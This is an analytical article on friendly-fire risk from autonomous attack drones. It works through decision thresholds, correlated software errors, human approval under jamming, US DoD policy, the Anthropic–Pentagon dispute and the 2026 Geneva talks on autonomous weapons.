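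Software updates make it harder to build up an error count across trials. CSIS notes that recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. Each update may correct old errors and introduce new ones, so evaluators can't simply combine results from different versions. They can replay old recordings through the new version overnight, which would catch many new errors on familiar scenes, but they would still need new recordings to cover later changes to either side's equipment or camouflage.

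## What error rate would make autonomous engagement acceptable

Tests can show that a drone mislabels fewer than 1% of friendly vehicles, but they can't show whether 1% is low enough. The acceptable rate depends on how much an army gains by hitting an enemy, how much it loses by hitting a friend, and what else it could do with the same drone.

### The commander's calculation

Let B be the value of hitting an enemy, H the cost of hitting a friend, and p the probability that the object in view is an enemy. An attack gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth making if

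p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If hitting a friend is ten times as bad as hitting an enemy is good, the commander should attack only when the probability that the target is an enemy exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold rises to about 98%. These thresholds are calculated using ordinary decision theory and do not come from any army's manual.

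One way to choose the ratio is to count only the army's own lives. Suppose a mistaken strike kills one friendly soldier. If an enemy who gets away kills a friendly soldier one time in ten, H is ten times B, and if one time in fifty, H is fifty times B. An enemy about to fire on a trench might kill a friendly soldier one time in two, so H is twice B and the threshold is 67%. An army could therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for a tank attacking its positions than for a truck parked 30 kilometres behind the front.

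For simplicity, the formula assumes that the object is either a friend or an enemy, never a civilian or a wreck, and that the drone is equally likely to destroy either if it attacks. It also assumes that losses add up, so two friendly deaths are twice as bad as one, and that the only downside of not attacking is missing the chance to gain B.

The most important assumption is that p is accurate. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence, but labels with that score are right only 80% of the time. If H is ten times B, the commander expects an average gain of 0.45B per attack but loses an average of 1.2B.

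The probability that a target is an enemy also has to apply to the place where the drone is searching. If H is ten times B, that probability must be at least 91%. When the classifier that was 95% right about sides labels a target "enemy", the label is correct 98.7% of the time where enemies are common, but only 82.6% of the time where friends are common, which is below the threshold.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies a related philosophical test, Robert Nozick's idea of "tracking". Under this test, a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. A drone that labels every tank "enemy" will be right wherever all the tanks are Russian, but it would also label a Ukrainian tank "enemy". Its record is good because of where people sent it, so a commander can't rely on that record in an area with tanks from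 both sides.

Devitt also discusses a drone that normally checks a target against several sources, such as its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, its camera and internal software alone may not be enough to justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. But armies want self-targeting drones largely so that the drones can continue their missions when communications fail.

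### Why no single error rate is acceptable everywhere

The commander's threshold applies to one object at a time. To turn it into a requirement for software, an army also has to know how many friends and enemies the drone will meet. If the drone attacks everything it labels as an enemy, it breaks even when

share of friends mislabelled = (B ÷ H) × (enemies present ÷ friends present) × share of enemies correctly labelled

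Applied to the two areas in the earlier example, with software that correctly labels 95% of enemy vehicles, this gives the following limits:

| Vehicles in the area | Most friends it may mislabel, if H is 10 times B | If H is 50 times B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 enemy, 5 friendly | 38% | 7.6% |
| 5 enemy, 20 friendly | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The tolerable error rate varies by a factor of 80 even when the software stays the same. The 38% rate follows from the commander's judgment that one friendly vehicle is worth ten enemy ones. At that rate, the drones would hit 19 enemy vehicles and about two friendly ones. A commander who finds that result appalling should value a friendly vehicle at more than ten enemy ones.

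These four limits are also break-even points, where flying the drones is on average no better than leaving them on the ground, so a sensible requirement would be well below them. Even to show that its software stays under the strictest limit, an army would need about 630 independent encounters with friendly vehicles without an error.

Even a low error rate produces many friendly-fire strikes when an army uses a weapon often. If 1% of strikes hit friendly forces, 10,000 strikes include 100 on the army's own side. The calculation still favors using the weapon, because even if one friendly strike counts as much as fifty enemy hits, the 9,900 enemy hits outweigh the loss. But it gives the hundredth friendly strike the same weight as the first, so it leaves out the effects of repeated losses. Units that have lost people to their own drones may refuse to move while drones are searching, or commanders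 may ban the weapon, much as the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing freely after two shootdowns.

Scharre writes that policymakers would probably reject a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of fratricide per encounter with friendly forces, but might reasonably accept 1 in 10,000 if testing had confirmed it. He warns, however, that if the weapon encounters friendly forces millions of times, as the Defense Science Board thought Patriot batteries could have done, the lower rate would still result in hundreds of fratricides.

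He also doubts that institutions estimate such small risks honestly. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer. An army that badly wants a drone in service has a similar incentive to underestimate its risks.

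### Do machines only need to do better than people?

People also shoot their own side, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from software. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths, or 24%. Software that aims 1% of its strikes at friendly forces looks very safe by comparison.

The comparison is wrong because 24% is a share of deaths, not of attacks. That share depends on how many Americans Iraqi forces killed. If they had killed 1,130 instead of 113, and American troops had made the same mistakes, the share would have been 3%.

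The error rate is the number of attacks on friendly forces divided by the number of all attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that American forces made 100,000 attacks and that 30 of them caused the 35 deaths. The rate of fatal friendly fire would be 0.03% per attack, and a drone that killed friendly forces in 1% of its strikes would do so about 33 times as often as the people it replaced. The true number of attacks could be much higher or lower, and it would have to include attacks on friendly forces that killed nobody.

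Most other evidence on human friendly fire has the same gap. The Insider counts 17 Russian aircraft but doesn't give the total number of engagements. The Patriot record does include a total, with two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, but people and software both contributed to those errors, so it isn't a purely human rate. Tests of people and software on the same pictures, such as the Maven comparison that favoured human analysts, come closer to what is needed, but they don't measure how often either would attack friendly forces.

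A fair comparison would give people and software the same targets, at the same distance, with the same time to decide. If the software mistook fewer friendly forces for enemies under those conditions, the argument for using it would be strong, since insisting on human judgement would lead to more friendly-fire deaths.

An average error rate can hide errors that no person would make. Scharre cites an experiment in which a neural network, the type of software behind most image recognition, was more than 99.6% confident that patterns resembling static or wavy lines were animals or other objects. Such a network may match people on ordinary pictures, but its operators can't easily predict when it will fail. A commander who knows that new pilots confuse two types of truck at dusk can keep them away from those trucks at that hour, but it is much harder to plan around a mistake that makes no sense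 to a person.

A self-targeting drone should have to beat a person working with software, not just an unaided soldier. Scharre describes one such combination, the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software marks a zone around each friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person can react to something the designers didn't foresee.

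### What an army loses by waiting for a person

The argument for accepting some autonomous errors is strongest when jamming cuts the drone off from anyone who could approve the attack. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an object the drone has found is an enemy, and the harm of hitting a friend (H) is ten times the benefit of hitting an enemy (B). Attacking without approval is worth 0.45B on average. If the drone can ask an operator who approves attacks on nine in ten enemies and one in ten friends, the average rises to 0.805B, so asking is better even though 95% is above the 91% threshold for attacking.

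Suppose jamming blocks the link half the time. A drone that calls off the attack whenever it can't reach the operator is worth 0.40B on average, slightly less than one that never checks with the operator. The best drone checks when the link works and attacks without checking when it doesn't, and it is worth 0.63B.

At fifty to one, the result reverses. An attack without approval loses 1.55B on average, so the drone should give up whenever the link fails. Scharre calls a weapon that stops looking for new targets when it loses contact "fail-safe" and one that carries on "fail-deadly". The better design depends on the ratio and on how reliably the weapon identifies targets.

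Communications are also rarely cut off completely. Scharre suggests that a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam. The link could be slow, because it would only have to carry a picture and an answer. Fibre-optic cables are another solution within their range.

The shortage of soldiers is a good reason to automate flying and searching, but a weaker reason to automate the final decision. If each 20-minute flight needs one ten-second approval, one person could in principle approve targets for 120 drones, provided the requests arrived one at a time. A real operator would handle far fewer, and someone approving a target every ten seconds for hours would probably stop checking properly. Still, most of the saving in soldiers comes from no longer needing a pilot for each drone.

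Deaths from missing an enemy are harder to dismiss, because they are the reason B isn't zero. If 50 armed infiltrators are moving towards a position and a drone set to fire cautiously ignores them all, the army may lose more people than a less cautious drone would have killed by mistake. But stopping the infiltrators counts as a benefit of the self-targeting drone only if nothing else could have stopped them. If a piloted drone would have found 40 of them, only the other 10 count.

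The need for speed can be another reason to accept autonomous engagement. More than 30 countries have air and missile defences that can fire without waiting for human approval, because a large salvo could overwhelm the operators. Scharre accepts these in narrow circumstances, where people can watch the weapon and physically switch it off. He sees much less need for autonomous weapons that target people, since attackers on foot are slow enough for a defender to approve each shot. Since he wrote, drones have shortened the time defenders have to react, but mainly to drones rather than to soldiers on foot.

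A country fighting for survival may not weigh the harms this calmly. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country under existential threat will use whatever means it can. He also considers keeping a human in the loop largely an illusion, because operators face so much pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, asking an operator for approval adds less safety than the calculation above assumes, but the drone's own identification is no more reliable.

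### The same error in every drone

The calculations so far treat errors as independent, which Scharre argues is wrong for autonomous weapons. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

If an army launches 100 drones a day and 1% of them hit friendly forces, it will average one friendly-fire strike a day. If the errors are independent, five or more will happen on only about one day in 290. Software that works perfectly on 49 days out of 50 could have the same average if, on the fiftieth, a new kind of cage on friendly trucks caused half of the drones to hit them. All 50 friendly-fire strikes would then happen on the same day. A test that reports only the average would give both systems the same score.

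The damage that day depends on how soon somebody notices the friendly fire. If the army launches its drones evenly over ten hours, it hits five friendly targets an hour. An officer who stops the launches one hour after the first hit prevents most of the damage, though drones already in the air may still hit friendly targets.

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. This rises with the weapon's warhead size, number of shots and rate of fire, the area it can reach and the time before anyone can intervene. He compares the American HARM missile with the Israeli Harpy, both of which home in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while the Harpy can search for over two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find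 a friendly radar. An army that can't make its software more accurate can still reduce the damage potential by shortening flights and launching fewer drones at once.

He applies the same logic to the Patriot case. The unusual events behind the F/A-18 shootdown probably wouldn't have happened again, but the conditions that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew could easily have recurred. People stepped in after the shootdowns, and he thinks a fully autonomous Patriot might have hit many more aircraft.

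One reasonable reply to this argument is that a small attack drone carries one warhead, so it can make only one fatal mistake, and Scharre notes that the operator of a single-use weapon can stop launching more. This protects an army that launches drones one by one and sees the results much more than it protects one that launches a swarm. After the reported test of ten self-targeting quadcopters near Bakhmut, people had to fly other drones to the area to find out what the first ones had hit, according to UNITED24 Media.

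Human errors aren't independent either. The Patriot crews had the same training and the same habit of trusting the screen, so other crews might well have made the same choice as the one that shot down the Tornado. People and software still differ, though less sharply, because crews can learn from a phone call that something has gone wrong.

Identical software also makes errors easier to correct. Once engineers find a flaw, a single update can fix every drone, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. However, the update can introduce a new flaw in all of them at once. An army could load different recognition models onto different drones so they don't all fail together, but it would then have to test each model separately.

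Another reply is that armed forces use weapons within a larger process of planning and control. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) gave this as one reason for judging that the commonly discussed fears about military AI posed a low real risk of fratricide and civilian casualties. The process did limit the risk in Zaporizhzhia, where planners picked a target area far from Russian troops, but for a drone without a radio link, the process ends at launch. CNA (2017) had also found a weakness in the process itself, which is that American systems often work together poorly. This increases the risk of fratricide, and CNA warned that the problem could be even greater for autonomous systems.

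Together, the replies show that mass fratricide can be avoided, mostly by launching a few drones at a time and getting feedback quickly. They don't justify sending hundreds of identical drones without radio links into an area where friendly troops might be.

### What American policy requires

The law of war gives soldiers little protection from their own side's mistakes. Its duty of distinction requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants, and related rules require them to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could satisfy the duty of distinction and still attack friendly troops. Preventing friendly fire therefore depends mostly on policy, training and military doctrine.

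The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It is partly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition covers friendly troops as well as civilians. The 2012 version covered only force "resulting in damage", but under the current wording, a missile fired at a friendly truck counts even if it misses. This is useful because near misses reveal errors before anyone dies.

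The directive doesn't quantify the "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. The more harm such an engagement could do, the more rigorous the testing must be, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Omitting a number makes sense because the tolerable rate depends so much on where and how an army uses a weapon, but it means that outsiders can't tell from the directive how many friendly strikes the Pentagon would accept.

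Several of its other requirements affect the risk of friendly fire. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. An American version of the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably need one before its operators switched it from propane tanks to trucks near the front.

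Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A system used like Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for supervised weapons, even though Patriot was involved in the best-documented case of friendly fire by an automated weapon. It would still need ordinary testing and approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

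The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Yearly reviews are to follow, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the update to treat the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would help with errors like the one that marked the Ukrainian Switchblade as hostile, where the fault lay in shared information and not in the weapon that fired.

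American doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine was revised in April and now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revised doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

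### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a public dispute arose over who should decide whether a system is reliable enough. Hindustan Times reports that the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons on the grounds that current AI is not reliable enough for them. Better test results could in principle answer that objection, but not the objection that a machine should never decide to kill.

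The Pentagon's demand would have made legality the limit. This is a weak standard for friendly fire, because a lawful weapon can still be too dangerous to an army's own troops. But the department has its own reasons to protect them, and the directive's testing rules go beyond what the law of war requires.

NDTV reports that when Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine in June, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons did not block anything the Pentagon was doing at the time. The practical disagreement is over whether a supplier should be able to withhold its model in the future, once the military considers it ready.

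The dispute also has limited relevance to the drones in Ukraine. Claude is a large general-purpose model, while attack drones mostly run small recognition models on cheap chips. We can infer little about one from evidence that the other is unreliable, so each would need its own friend-or-foe test.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) does this work. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The Zaporizhzhia drone would fit that description if the reports about it are right, but a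 drone that locks on to a target chosen by its pilot probably would not.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but doesn't decide whether it should be binding, so armies have no obligations under it yet. Hindustan Times reported that the text was not yet public in October, so it is unclear whether it includes a standard of reliability.

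It does refer to control and human judgement, but governments already disagree about what those terms mean. In another UN transcript, Türkiye says that these references create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government could use that reading to argue that choosing the search area before launch is enough control, but it isn't enough for friendly troops who move into the area later.

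The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument and to recommend its legal form. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

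The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. Its main concern is civilians, but the ban on targeting people would also remove the type of autonomous weapon most dangerous to friendly infantry. Drones that search for tanks or trucks could remain legal, so friendly crews could still be at risk.

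The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites a Guardian report that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want, and more than 100 reportedly favoured a treaty.

LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, but that its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. Ukraine's reported tests in Crimea and near Bakhmut seem to conflict with that prohibition.

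Even a binding agreement might do little about friendly fire. The experts' mandate concerns how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and that law mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight. Rules on predictability, time limits and search areas would help an army's own soldiers too, because a drone that stays where its commander sent it is less likely to attack anyone by mistake. But negotiators writing a treaty to protect civilians have no reason to limit how often a weapon may mistake its own army's T-72 for the enemy's.
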